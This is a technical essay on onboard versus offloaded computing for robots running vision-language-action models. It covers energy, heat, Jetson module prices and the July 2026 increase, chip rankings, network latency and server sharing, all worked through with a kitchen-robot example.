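Developers usually measure inference on a fixed set of images. Li and colleagues call the result inference efficiency and distinguish it from embodied efficiency, which covers how long the whole task takes, how far the robot moves and how smoothly. In one example, they removed the least important parameters of π0.5 and had it put a package of cream cheese into a basket. It succeeded every time with either 5% or 20% of the parameters removed, but its average time rose from 13 seconds at 5% to 21 seconds at 20% because it fumbled the grasp. At 44 ms per inference, the extra eight seconds would be enough for about 180 inferences.

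Li and colleagues picked this example because it is extreme. Averaged over all LIBERO tasks, removing 10% of π0.5's parameters made tasks take only 3% longer. But on another benchmark, removing 5% of π0's parameters made the gripper travel 46% farther, while the success rate fell by only 0.2 points. With simulated 4-bit quantization, the jerk score rose by 3.5% for π0.5 and by 19.5% for π0. Success rates don't measure any of these changes. All of these tests took place in simulation, where motors don't heat up or wear out.

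Comparing a compressed model's actions with the original's on recorded images is not a reliable test either. In Bukhari and colleagues' experiments, models whose actions differed from the original's by an average of 0.2% to 3.6% all succeeded about equally often. In the harder simulation, a method with a 3.3% difference lost 2.3 points, while one with a 3.6% difference lost none. The average can mislead because a wrong movement at the moment of grasping may raise it less than harmless detours do.

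Some faults appear only when the robot's own actions lead to an unusual camera image. During one of Bukhari and colleagues' runs, a value inside the quantized model became too large for its 16-bit format, and the program crashed. The problem had not appeared with the recorded images. Xu and colleagues found that two compilations of π0.5 could give opposite gripper commands for the same image. They checked only 11 images and did not test whether the robot would have dropped anything.

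Simulated success rates usually ignore speed. In the standard LIBERO test, the simulation pauses while the model computes, so a model that needs five seconds can score as high as one that needs 50 ms. But in real-robot tests reported in 2024, the 8-bit version of OpenVLA, an early open VLA, did worse than the 4-bit version, although it stored the parameters more precisely. The 8-bit version ran more slowly, so the robot's movements no longer matched the timing in the training data.

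## Power, heat and price

The kitchen robot's computer has to run on the robot's battery, get rid of its heat inside the robot's body, and cost little enough that someone will buy the robot. The running time on one charge is the battery's capacity divided by the total load:

running time = E/(P(rest) + P(computer))

E is the battery's capacity in watt-hours, and P(rest) is the power that everything except the computer draws. For the kitchen robot, E is 216 watt-hours and P(rest) is 30 W. *Offload or Overload* (2026), a study of computing for mobile robots, gives the same values for the Stretch 3, a one-armed robot on wheels. The kitchen robot runs for 216/(30 + 6) = 6 hours with a small board that draws 6 W, about as much as a Raspberry Pi 5, and for 216/(30 + 60) = 2.4 hours with a 60 W module.

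| Average power of the computer | Running time | Computer's share of the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 W | 6.0 hours | 17% |
| 15 W | 4.8 hours | 33% |
| 25 W | 3.9 hours | 45% |
| 60 W | 2.4 hours | 67% |
| 130 W | 1.4 hours | 81% |

To run for six hours with the 60 W module, the robot would need a 540 watt-hour battery. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, the extra capacity adds 1.6 kg. A 25 kg robot on wheels can carry that, though it takes up space and costs money.

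The computer's average power depends on how often it runs its models:

P(computer) = P(idle) + r × e

Here r is the number of inferences per second and e is the energy of each one in joules (1 joule is 1 watt for 1 second). *VLA-ULAP* (2026) reports 40.5 joules per inference for GR00T N1.7 on a workstation graphics card, not counting idle power. Three inferences a second would add 121 W. The paper's own small model, which predicts actions between calls to the large one, uses only 0.12 joules on a Jetson Orin Nano. Written answers take far more energy. In *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026), one 256-token answer from a model with 12 billion parameters took 943 joules, including idle power. A robot that generated one such answer a minute would use an average of 16 W on them.

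### The same watts in a drone and a car

A drone also needs power to lift its computer. In theory, the power a given set of rotors needs to hover grows with the drone's weight to the power of 1.5. Suppose a 1 kg drone needs 150 W to hover and has a 50 watt-hour battery, enough for 20 minutes. Its builder adds a module that weighs 200 g with its heat sink and draws 15 W. Hovering now takes 150 × 1.2^1.5 = 197 W, which brings the total to 212 W and cuts the flight time to 14 minutes. About three quarters of the extra power goes into lifting the module. A bigger battery helps less than it would on a ground robot, because the drone has to lift the battery too.

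The same module barely reduces the range of an electric car. A car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 km draws an average of 7,500 W at 50 km/h. A 60 kilowatt-hour battery gives it a range of 400 km, which an extra 60 W would shorten by about 3 km and a 1,000 W computer would shorten by 47 km. Carmakers can therefore use much more powerful computers than the builders of small robots can, but they still have to cool them.

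### Why a sealed machine slows down

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Once the temperature has settled,

chip temperature = air temperature + P × R

P is the chip's power and R is the thermal resistance, or how many degrees each watt warms the chip. A fan lowers R by moving air past the heat sink. Suppose the kitchen robot's case is sealed to keep out crumbs and spilled coffee, R is 1.5 °C per watt, and the chip must stay below 85 °C. In a 25 °C kitchen, the chip can sustain (85 − 25)/1.5 = 40 W. In 40 °C air beside an oven, it can sustain only 30 W. A fan that lowered R to 0.5 °C per watt would allow 120 W at 25 °C, but it would let in dust and could fail.

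The chip can exceed these limits for a while because the heat sink takes time to warm up. Half a kilogram of aluminum takes 450 joules to warm by one degree, so with that much in the heat sink, the chip in the sealed case could run at 60 W for about 12 minutes before it reached 85 °C. Most chips then lower their clock speed, which is called throttling.

The Raspberry Pi that slowed by 24% in *Seeing at the Edge* ran at an average of about 2,000 MHz after it began to throttle, down from 2,400, and at times dropped to 1,500. A calculation limited by the processor takes 1.6 times as long at 1,500 MHz as at 2,400, so throttling makes delays more variable as well as longer on average.

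A slowdown of that size could make the kitchen robot hit the cupboard door. With the compiled version of π0.5, which takes 157 ms per inference on Thor, and camera and motor delays of 66 ms, the robot needs up to 380 ms to respond. At 1 m/s, it has 450 ms. If throttling cut the number of inferences per second by 24%, each would take 207 ms and the robot would need up to 479 ms to respond, 29 ms more than it has.

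Throttling can also slow programs that didn't cause the heat. The survey *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) points out that a module's main processor and its AI processors usually share one heat limit. A busy GPU can therefore slow the main processor and the programs on it that read the sensors and time the control loops.

A computer without a fan can sometimes run a model without throttling. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi 4 with no fan ran a small vision model for 30 minutes in a 21 °C room and never got hotter than 53 °C. It drew less than 6 W, and its detection time varied by 1.1%.

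### What power caps cost

A builder can avoid surprises by setting a lower power limit in advance that the machine can sustain on a hot day. Nvidia's modules have power modes for this purpose. *Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (Taherin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists what each mode of a Jetson AGX Orin switches off. The GPU column below shows the number of active GPU units multiplied by their clock speed.

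| Power mode | Active CPU cores | GPU capacity | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 W | 12 | 64% | 100% |
| 30 W | 8 | 24% | 100% |
| 15 W | 4 | 12% | 67% |

Cutting power by 40%, from 50 to 30 W, reduces the GPU's capacity by 62%. Taherin and colleagues ran several VLAs in each mode and found that this step slowed them especially sharply, above all the models that need a lot of arithmetic. A smaller model kept more of its speed. By the roofline rule, stages limited by memory should slow least, because the memory runs at full speed down to 30 W. But reducing the GPU's capacity also lowers the chip's balance point from about 208 operations per byte to about 50, so even an action expert that processes 50 tokens at once leaves little arithmetic capacity unused.

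Even without a cap, the fastest model tested needed 0.29 seconds to produce 16 actions. Each test ran 100 inferences in a row, which takes that model about half a minute, so the results show the effects of the caps, not those of heat.

A lower power mode can use more energy if it makes a task take longer. *CucumberVision at the Edge* used a Jetson Orin Nano to measure 44 cucumbers from camera images. In the 15 W mode, the module drew 10.1 W and finished in 183 seconds. In the 7 W mode, it drew 7.2 W but took 446 seconds, so it used 73 joules per cucumber instead of 42. Excluding idle power, the two modes used similar amounts, 23 and 20 joules, so most of the difference came from keeping the module on for longer.

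While a robot waits for its computer, the rest of the robot keeps using energy. With the kitchen robot's 30 W included, the same job would take 167 joules per cucumber in the 15 W mode and 377 in the 7 W mode. The 7 W mode makes sense only when it is fast enough to keep the robot moving.

Quantization can fail to save energy for the same reason. Bukhari and colleagues measured the energy used over whole simulated tasks on Thor and found that quantized models never used less than the originals. Their measurements include the energy used by the simulator, which ran on the same module. They also fixed the clock speeds and ran the fan at maximum, which kept the chip at or below 56 °C. The results therefore don't cover a hot robot with a small fan.

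### What the modules cost

Most published VLA measurements on embedded hardware use Nvidia's Jetson family. The table gives list prices for orders of at least 1,000 modules, before and after Nvidia raised them in July 2026.

| Module | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Old price | Price since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 8GB | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | $299 | $399 |
| Orin NX 16GB | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W | $599 | $999 |
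| AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | $1,599 | $2,999 |
| Thor T4000 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–70 W | $1,999 | $2,999 |
| Thor T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | $2,999 | $4,999 |

A builder also needs cooling, storage and a carrier board, which connects the module to the cameras and motors. Developer kits include these parts, but NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* rules out using the kits in products.

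The two Thor modules have the same memory bandwidth, so a VLA limited mainly by that bandwidth should run at a similar speed on both. NVIDIA plans to start selling a cheaper module, the T3000, in early 2027. It has 32 GB of memory, the same bandwidth and about half the T5000's power draw, and NVIDIA says it runs VLAs about as fast. Its memory is ample for π0 alone, but *Offload or Overload* found that a full set of mapping, planning, navigation and manipulation models needed about 50 GB.

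The cheapest modules can instead have enough memory but uneven timing. In the same study, a robot had to avoid an unexpected obstacle around a corner. It succeeded in all 20 attempts with Thor or AGX Orin, but in only 14 with the smaller Nano module. The Nano's average delay was about the same, but its slowest map updates took up to half a second.

Rival products include Huawei's Ascend chips and Intel's graphics cards. The thread *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, on a forum for robot developers, also lists AMD, Qualcomm and the Raspberry Pi as alternatives, though the developer who started it considers Jetson's software the most mature. Carmakers such as Tesla and XPeng design their own chips, which have no public list price.

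### The price rise of July 2026

Nvidia raised the price of every Jetson product in July 2026 without an announcement. VideoCardz noticed the change first, and the embedded-computing news site CNX Software reported it on July 22. ServerNews' *NVIDIA повысила цены на модули Jetson* (2026) ("Nvidia has raised prices for Jetson modules") reproduces the price list from that report, and Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* gives the same figures. The Thor developer kit went from $3,499 to $5,499, the AGX Orin 32GB module from $899 to $1,799, and the old Jetson Nano from $99 to $199. The smallest increases were 33%. Nvidia's own shop lists the Thor kit at the new price.

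Nvidia gave no reason for raising prices, and the products hadn't changed. Notebookcheck reports that industry observers suspect the high price of memory chips, and good circumstantial evidence supports this. Nvidia had already blamed memory supply when it raised the price of a desktop AI computer from $3,999 to $4,699, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Sees $700 Price Hike Due To Ongoing Memory Shortages*. Connect Tech, which builds systems around Jetson modules, says memory prices rose 50 to 55% in a single quarter of 2026. Nvidia also recommends the T3000 as a way to cut costs "amid high memory prices".

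A higher price per gigabyte of memory can't be the whole explanation, because the increases don't match the amount of memory in each module. The 4 GB Orin Nano went up by $150, but the 8 GB version went up by only $100. The AGX Orin 64GB went up by $1,400 and the T4000, which has the same amount of memory, by $1,000. JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026) notes that these two modules now cost the same, although the T4000 is a generation newer. Different types of memory, old stock or a wish to move customers to newer products could all contribute.

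For some products, the increase also looks smaller over a longer period. The Orin Nano developer kit launched at $499 in 2023, later fell to $249, and then rose to $399.

For a cheap robot, the computing module can now be the most expensive part. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the Unitree G1 as the lowest-priced humanoid, at nearly $10,000. A T5000 used to cost about 30% of that and now costs half. An Orin Nano 8GB costs 4%, but it has less than half the T5000's bandwidth and a sixteenth of its memory. At list price, a T5000 would account for an eighth of the price of a $40,000 car.

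As modules become more expensive, software that uses less memory saves more money. According to NVIDIA, companies including the humanoid makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut memory use by up to 15 GB and could switch from the AGX Orin 64GB to the 32GB version. The switch saved $700 per robot at the old prices and saves $1,200 at the new ones.

### Can a smaller chip beat a flagship?

Zhou and colleagues argue that developers test too many VLAs on the RTX 4090, a flagship desktop card, and that a "right-sized" chip is often a better choice for a robot. They ran several models on chips from three makers and ranked the combinations by cost, energy and time. Their results for π0, from April 2026, predate the Jetson price rise. The last column assumes that the energy covers 100 inferences. If it covered only one, the RTX 4090 would have drawn more than 23,000 W, which isn't possible.

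| Chip | Memory and bandwidth | Cost | Energy | Time per inference | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 24 GB, 1,000 GB/s | $3,500 | 2.40 kJ | 102 ms | 234 W |
| Nvidia Thor | 128 GB, 273 GB/s | $3,400 | 1.28 kJ | 246 ms | 52 W |
| Nvidia AGX Orin | 64 GB, 204 GB/s | $1,999 | 1.87 kJ | 921 ms | 20 W |
| Intel B60 Pro | 24 GB, 456 GB/s | $599 | 6.36 kJ | 307 ms | 208 W |
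| Huawei Ascend 310P | 48 GB, 205 GB/s | $1,030 | 2.62 kJ | 818 ms | 32 W |

The flagship RTX 4090 still ranks first overall for π0. Thor ranks first for SmolVLA, and the Ascend 310P for GR00T. If speed doesn't count, the Ascend 310P has the best combination of cost and energy for π0. Multiplying the columns gives the same two results for π0. The RTX 4090 has the lowest product of cost, energy and time, and the Ascend 310P has the lowest product of cost and energy.

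With Nvidia's new developer kit prices and nothing else changed, Thor drops from second to third in the overall ranking, behind the Intel card.

The claim is best supported for energy. Thor used about half as much energy as the RTX 4090. It was also the most energy-efficient when Zhou and colleagues ran π0.5 on a real arm, although the RTX 4090 finished the task sooner. If the kitchen robot ran π0 without a break, its battery would last 2.6 hours with Thor, 54 minutes with the cheap Intel card and 49 minutes with the RTX 4090. But Thor saves energy rather than money, since it cost almost as much as the flagship even before the price rise.

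Multiplying money, energy and time together also gives a 10% saving in any of them the same value, which is rarely right for a robot. If the kitchen robot works 12,000 hours over five years, a 60 W module uses 720 kilowatt-hours, which cost $144 at 20 cents each. That is a small fraction of the price of a T5000. Saving energy matters for this robot because it can then run longer between charges.

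Zhou and colleagues recommend ruling out chips that are too slow before ranking the rest. At 1 m/s, with the camera and motor delays used earlier and a door that opens just after the camera takes an image, only the RTX 4090 would let the kitchen robot respond within 450 ms. Thor would need up to 558 ms. Compiling the model can make a smaller chip fast enough. It cut Thor's inference time to 163 ms, which reduces the response time to 392 ms, but the Ascend 310P would still need 766 ms after compilation.

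The ranking also assumes that a model succeeds equally often on every chip that runs it with the same precision. This is true of LIBERO, where the simulation waits for the model, but not of a moving robot. In *Offload or Overload*, a two-armed robot running π0.5 had to pass a roll of tape from one arm to the other and put it in a box. It succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts with Thor and in 30% with AGX Orin. Each inference took 144 ms on Thor and 440 ms on AGX Orin, where the delay made the arms stop and start. Thor drew only slightly more power. At these rates, the robot would need an average of 1.25 attempts to succeed with Thor and 3.3 with AGX Orin, so AGX Orin would use more time and energy per success, although it is cheaper to buy.

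### Paying for durability and supply

Robots that work outdoors or in factories need hardware that survives heat, cold and vibration. The *Jetson FAQ* compares the standard AGX Orin with its industrial version:

| | Standard | Industrial |
|---|---|---|
| Operating temperature | −25 to 80 °C | −40 to 85 °C |
| Rated vibration while running | None given | 5 g |
| Humidity test at 85 °C | 168 hours | 1,000 hours |
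| Memory error correction | No | Yes |
| Operating life | 5 years | 10 years |
| Maximum power | 60 W | 75 W |

Error correction stores extra bits with the data so the chip can detect and repair flipped bits. The industrial version of the older AGX Xavier also has a pair of small processors that do the same calculations in lockstep, so a difference between their results exposes a fault. These features take up space on the chip, and the longer tests take more time and reject more parts. The industrial AGX Orin cost $550 more than the standard 64GB module until July 2026. The gap is now $200 because the standard module's price rose by more. Carmakers usually require chips to pass further stress tests.

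Safety certification adds to the cost of a chip without making it faster. It requires documenting the design, analyzing how each part could fail and having an outside body check the results. This cost is largely fixed, so it adds the most per unit to products that sell in small numbers. If it came to $2 million, it would add $2,000 to each of 1,000 robots but only $20 to each of 100,000. NVIDIA plans a version of the T3000 with built-in functional safety, the IGX T3000, which is no faster than the ordinary T3000.

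Long-term supply matters because replacing a module can mean designing a new carrier board, measuring every delay again and repeating part of the certification. In the *Jetson FAQ*, Nvidia promises to keep modules available for at least five years, and it once listed July 2031 as the end date for the industrial AGX Xavier. But in April 2026, CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* reported that Nvidia was retiring several older families early because the memory they use had become scarce. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia accelerates end of life for some Jetson AI processors*, Connect Tech set July 1, 2026 as the deadline for final orders, including for an industrial AGX Xavier, and will ship the last of them in July 2027. That is four years earlier than buyers of the industrial Xavier had planned for. Owners of the smaller Xavier NX can't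 replace it with an Orin NX on the same board because the two modules' pins don't match.

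## Computing on the machine, on a nearby server or in the cloud

A robot can run its models on its own computer, on a server in the same building (an edge server) or in a distant data center (the cloud). Engineers call the last two options offloading. A remote computer can be much faster than an embedded module and uses none of the robot's battery, but the robot has to send its camera images over a network and wait for the actions to come back:

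L = t(upload) + t(queue) + t(inference) + t(download)

The queue is the wait while the server works on other robots' requests. Each transfer takes

t(transfer) = base latency + amount of data/bandwidth

Jiang and colleagues use this second formula in VLA-Perf. Their results imply that a request with three small, compressed images is about 47 kilobytes. Over a 4G phone network with a base latency of 25 ms and an upload bandwidth of 19 megabits per second, the upload takes 25 + 20 = 45 ms. The actions contain so little data that the download takes only the base latency, another 25 ms. A B100 data-center chip needs 3 ms to run π0, so the answer arrives after 73 ms.

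The table gives VLA-Perf's predictions for π0. The last column gives the kitchen robot's slowest response to the cupboard door, which is again the time for two answers plus 66 ms for the camera and motors.

| Computer | Connection | Latency | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor, onboard | None | 53 ms | 171 ms |
| B100, nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 83 ms |
| B100, nearby | 5G | 28 ms | 122 ms |
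| B100, nearby | 4G | 73 ms | 212 ms |
| B100, cloud | Wired, fast route | 23 ms | 113 ms |
| B100, cloud | 4G, slow route | 273 ms | 613 ms |

Only the last connection is too slow for the kitchen robot, which has 450 ms to respond at 1 m/s. Even on that connection, the robot could send new images every 20 ms without waiting for earlier answers, which would cut its slowest response time to about 359 ms. But these predictions don't account for queues, lost data or imperfect software.

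They also assume that the network never fails. A connection that works 99.9% of the time is down for 29 seconds in an eight-hour day. An action chunk of 50 actions at 20 ms each can cover a one-second gap, but the robot would travel up to a meter using an old image.

### Three robots and six chips

*Offload or Overload*, by Sara Pohland of UC Berkeley and six colleagues at Microsoft, compares the three locations on three real robots. The first was the $25,000 Stretch 3, which has the same battery and base load as the kitchen robot. The others were the TurtleBot 4, a $2,000 wheeled robot with no arm, and a fixed pair of SO-101 arms that cost about $300 each. The onboard chips were Thor, a 32 GB AGX Orin and the small Orin Nano. The edge computers were a DGX Spark workstation and a server with an L4 graphics card, and an A100 data-center GPU ran in the cloud. The researchers repeated each task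 20 times. In the comparison below, the round trip to the A100 took less than 15 ms.

| Task | Robot | A100, cloud | Thor | AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a map with named objects from 30 s of video | TurtleBot 4 | Reference time | 59% longer | 383% longer |
| Find out whether the lab door is open | Stretch 3 | 312 s | 360 s | 511 s |
| Avoid an unexpected obstacle | TurtleBot 4 | 100% success | 100% success | 100% success |
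| Pass a roll of tape between arms and box it within 70 s | SO-101 pair | 80% success | 80% success | 30% success |
| Run DreamZero once | None (recorded video) | 6.2 s | 19.3 s | Too large |

On the Orin Nano, obstacle avoidance fell to 70%. Even without DreamZero, the full set of models needs roughly 50 GB, which is more than either Orin module can hold. Loading each model only when the robot needs it would take many seconds per switch.

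The drop from 80% to 30% means 6 successes instead of 16, which is too large a difference to be chance. The arms failed mainly at picking up the tape and handing it over, where an error of a few centimeters can make them drop it. But Thor did as well as the A100, even though each inference took 144 ms instead of about 60 ms. The result is therefore an argument against using a slow module, since a faster one solves the problem as well as a remote server does.

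The case for offloading is stronger with DreamZero, which predicts future video along with the robot's actions and needs more than 120 GB of memory. To be useful, it has to finish each prediction in under a second. Neither Thor nor a single A100 is nearly that fast, and reaching that speed currently takes two of Nvidia's GB200 server units.

Offloading also saves battery power. The Stretch 3 would run for six hours, like the kitchen robot with its small board, if its onboard GPU were replaced with a 6 W Raspberry Pi that only relays data. With Thor, the battery drains up to 160% faster, which can cut the running time to about 2.3 hours.

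Meseguer Valenzuela and Bartolín Arnau (2026), in *ORICF*, found a similar effect on a smaller scale. Their wheeled robot answers spoken questions about how many people it can see. Moving its models to a nearby server cut the median load on its processor from 95% to 16%. The computer's power, estimated from the load rather than measured, fell from 24 to 8.2 W. With the same saving, the kitchen robot would run about 1.7 hours longer. However, an owner would hardly notice if the count came slightly late, and the experiment did not include network faults.

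Sending images also takes energy. *VLA-ULAP* cites measurements of hundreds of millijoules per image sent over Wi-Fi. At 300 millijoules each, sending six images a second would use about 2 W.

### Small delays and compressed video

In *Offload or Overload*, the tape handover succeeded 80% of the time on the DGX Spark over an ideal network. Adding random delays in each direction, averaging 10 ms with a standard deviation of 15 ms, reduced success to 70%. Replacing the DGX Spark with the faster A100 brought it back to 80%. In the obstacle test, similar delays reduced success from 100% to 80%.

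These are drops of two and four successes out of 20, so the first could easily be chance and the second is weak evidence at best. If the effect is real, variation in the delay may matter more than its average, since the robot used real-time chunking, which joins each new plan to the old one and should absorb a constant delay of this size. With this distribution, roughly one trip in 40 takes longer than 40 ms.

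Video can overload the network. Three cameras, each recording 30 images a second at 640 × 480 pixels, produced about 100 megabits per second with lossless compression. The 5G connection in VLA-Perf can upload only 80 megabits per second. After one second of streaming, 20 megabits would still be waiting to be sent, so the newest image would arrive a quarter of a second late, and the delay would keep growing.

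Stronger compression reduced the stream to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second, but the arms succeeded less often. The map of named objects depended on how the researchers saved the data. The full video, at 15 images a second, used 20.3 megabits per second and produced a map with 59 objects.

| Video sent | Megabits per second | Share of the 59 objects found |
|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480, 10 images a second | 13.7 | 91.5% |
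| 320 × 240, 15 images a second | 5.4 | 84.7% |
| 640 × 480, 1 image a second | 1.8 | 71.2% |
| 160 × 120, 15 images a second | 1.7 | 81.4% |

At about the same data rate, small images taken often were better than large images taken rarely. A robot arm can instead send only the images its model needs. If the model runs twice a second, this takes about 7 megabits per second without any loss of quality.

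### One server for many robots

A server that works for one robot is idle most of the time, because the robot spends longer carrying out each action chunk than the server spends computing it. If N robots each send f requests a second and each request takes s seconds of GPU time, the average load is

U = N × f × s

*Offload or Overload* reports that one π0.5 request takes 63 ms on an A100 in its sharing tests. With four robots each sending two requests a second, U = 4 × 2 × 0.063 ≈ 0.5, so the GPU is busy about half the time. By this measure, it could serve up to seven robots.

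Deadlines lower the number of robots a server can support. If all N robots send a request at once and the server handles them in turn, the last answer is ready after N × s. For four robots that is 253 ms. If each answer must be ready within 200 ms, the server can guarantee this for only three robots, even though a calculation from average load gives seven.

Such collisions are common. With four robots and random timing, about a third of requests arrive while the GPU is still working on another. Because the robots send requests at regular intervals, if two robots' requests collide once, they will collide again in every cycle until something shifts their timing. A server can prevent this by spacing the requests out, as long as the robots' tasks allow it.

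Batching, in which the GPU processes several requests together, also helps. The GPU took 158 ms to process four π0.5 requests, 10% longer than Thor takes for one. A small language model gained even more, producing four answers in 1.37 seconds, compared with 1.22 seconds for one. An image-segmentation model gained nothing, because a single request already kept the GPU fully busy. A request that arrives just after a batch has started has to wait for the whole batch to finish.

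*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) presents Robion, a server program meant to fill these gaps. A VLA's language part is usually limited by arithmetic on a server GPU, while its action expert is limited by memory. Robion therefore runs the language part for one batch at the same time as the action expert for the previous batch, and keeps some of the GPU's processing units free for the action expert. If the server hosts several models, it first runs the request with the least time left.

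Each model's deadline was the time it takes to run on Thor in a 70 W mode, 156 ms for π0. At two requests a second per robot, one RTX 6000 Pro graphics card could serve 18 robots running π0 with 98% of answers on time. With 20 robots, the share on time dropped to 82%, and with ordinary software that runs each batch from start to finish, it dropped to zero. The number of robots a card can serve also depends on how often they send requests. In another test, one card could serve 27 robots sending one request a second, but only nine sending four a second.

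An on-time rate of 98% means each robot receives a late answer about every 25 seconds. A robot arm can tolerate these delays if it has unused actions left in its chunk, but they are unsafe for a robot that relies on the server to notice a person in its path.

Adamopoulos and colleagues calculate that sharing one server card, at about $16,000, among 20 robots makes the hardware 6.8 times cheaper than buying each robot a $5,500 Thor computer. This leaves out the rest of the server, the network and the small computer that each robot still needs. A factory would want a spare card if 20 robots depended on one, and with the spare, sharing is only 3.4 times cheaper. For one or two robots, buying Thor computers is cheaper.

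In these experiments, a program imitating robots sent the requests, and the network delays came from VLA-Perf's assumptions. Real robots also compete for the radio channel, so a fleet can slow its own network before it uses all of the GPU's capacity. In *Offload or Overload*, researchers replayed a Stretch 3 robot's data stream of about 50 megabits per second for a growing number of devices on a carefully configured Wi-Fi 6 network. The average round trip for another, idle device rose to almost 25 ms, with a standard deviation of up to 50 ms.

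Jobs that share a GPU also slow each other down. When π0.5 shared an A100 with the mapping program, its inference took 75% longer under the GPU's default rules and 230% longer under another common setting. Reserving 90% of the processing units for π0.5 cut the slowdown to 3%, but each map update then took 3.6 times as long. This trade-off is reasonable here because map updates can be delayed.

*ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) lets the factory's operator set such priorities in advance. The operator lists the models each robot needs, their deadlines and what the robot should do if an answer is late, such as stop, try again or call a person. A scheduler then decides which GPU runs what. With up to 64 simulated robots on eight H200 GPUs, this produced up to 12 times as many on-time actions, weighted by importance, as giving each robot or each model its own GPU. Much of that gain comes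 from sharing GPUs, because eight dedicated GPUs can serve at most eight robots. Compared with shared servers that lacked the scheduler, the gain was at most 2.4 times. These figures do not measure how many products the factory finishes.

### Occasional calls and split models

A robot can also call the large model only occasionally. In *VLA-ULAP*, a remote VLA produces one action chunk, and a network on the robot produces the next few from fresh camera images, the robot's position and its most recent actions. The local network has 7.4 million parameters, about 1/400 of the VLA's 3 billion, and runs in 21 ms on an Orin Nano. The two models alternate on a fixed schedule; at a local share of 75%, three local predictions follow each remote call.

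In simulation, this removed 45 to 77% of the remote calls and kept 95 to 98.5% of the original success rate. On a real SO-101 arm that put a ping-pong ball into a bowl and a glue stick into a cup, it removed about 70% of the calls. With the objects in unfamiliar positions, the arm succeeded in 22 of 25 attempts with the ball and all 25 with the glue stick, the same as with the remote model alone. In these trials the local network ran on a Mac, and the researchers measured its speed on the Orin Nano separately.

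Local predictions can also raise a robot's success rate. In two simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the researchers gave the remote model a delay of three control steps and the local network none. Success rose from 77.5% to 88.5% in one task and from 50% to 65.5% in the other, with about half the remote calls.

If each robot calls the server 70% less often, the server could support about three times as many robots on average. But the local network has learned only the tasks in its training data, so it could not simply take over in an unfamiliar kitchen if the connection failed. According to the paper, the local network is also not a safety controller.

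Jiang and colleagues found that splitting one model between robot and server, with the large language part on the server and the small action expert on the robot, usually combines the drawbacks of both locations. The action expert needs the language part's intermediate results, which come to about 15 megabytes for π0, more than 300 times as much data as the images. Downloading them takes 44 ms over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 ms over 5G, and the action expert then needs another 26 ms on Thor. Over Wi-Fi 7, the split model would take about 75 ms, compared with 53 ms entirely on Thor and 8 ms entirely on the server. The split model was faster than the onboard version only over a fast cable, which a mobile robot can't use. Two-speed designs such as Helix pass a much shorter list of numbers from the slow model to the fast one, so the transfer would delay them less.

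### Frontier models that direct robots

Sending text takes even less data than sending a list of numbers. In July, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented a Google model that plans a task in steps and leaves the movements to other programs. Developers reach it over the internet and register the robot's abilities, such as a VLA or a navigation program, as tools that the model can call. The model receives video continuously, so it can prepare the next step while the robot carries out the current one. In one demonstration, it directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a bag of popcorn.

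The model also has to recognize when a step is finished. Given a video of a task, it correctly identified which fifth of the task the robot had reached 57% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When tested on finding the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. With that error, a robot that pours 30 ml a second would pour about 29 ml too much or too little. The model is therefore precise enough to choose the next step but not to control the pour.

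Google has since used a general frontier model in the same role. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon directed Spot to throw away soda cans in a foot-pedal bin. Argon first built a simulated copy of the bin and practiced standing on three legs in simulation. In another demonstration, Argon had a robot arm set a fallen mug upright and put a napkin inside. Its instructions allow two to 20 rounds of looking at a camera image and sending a command, depending on how much precision the task needs.

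One command lowers the gripper at 3 cm/s until it meets resistance. With the stiff counter from the earlier example, the force would take 67 ms after contact to pass 20 newtons, which is too little time for a large model in the cloud to look at a new image and respond. The program that controls the arm therefore has to detect the contact and stop the gripper. Argon decides where the gripper should go down, and the arm can wait a few seconds for that decision.

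### The case for offloading and the case for onboard computing

Supporters of offloading argue that powerful computers should sit outside the robot. *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's view that moving inference off the robot can improve task success and efficiency and make room for more advanced models. Jiang and colleagues, who developed ROSA at Nvidia and Stanford, call it a misconception that robots need their own GPUs. They argue that the speed of a data-center chip can outweigh the network delay, and that a good factory network costs little compared with the GPUs. They also point to battery drain, using the humanoid Figure 02 as an example. It runs for about five hours on 2.25 kilowatt-hours, an average of 450 W, and its two onboard GPUs account for up to half of that.

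On the other hand, Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that many robots have to work without network latency or an internet connection. Google therefore offers a VLA that runs on the robot itself, alongside the ER 2 planner. Computing onboard also keeps the images on the robot. Even the most compressed video stream in the tape experiment would add up to 23 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, and in a home much of it would show the people who live there. A failed onboard module also stops only one robot, rather than stopping every robot that depends on it as a failed server would.

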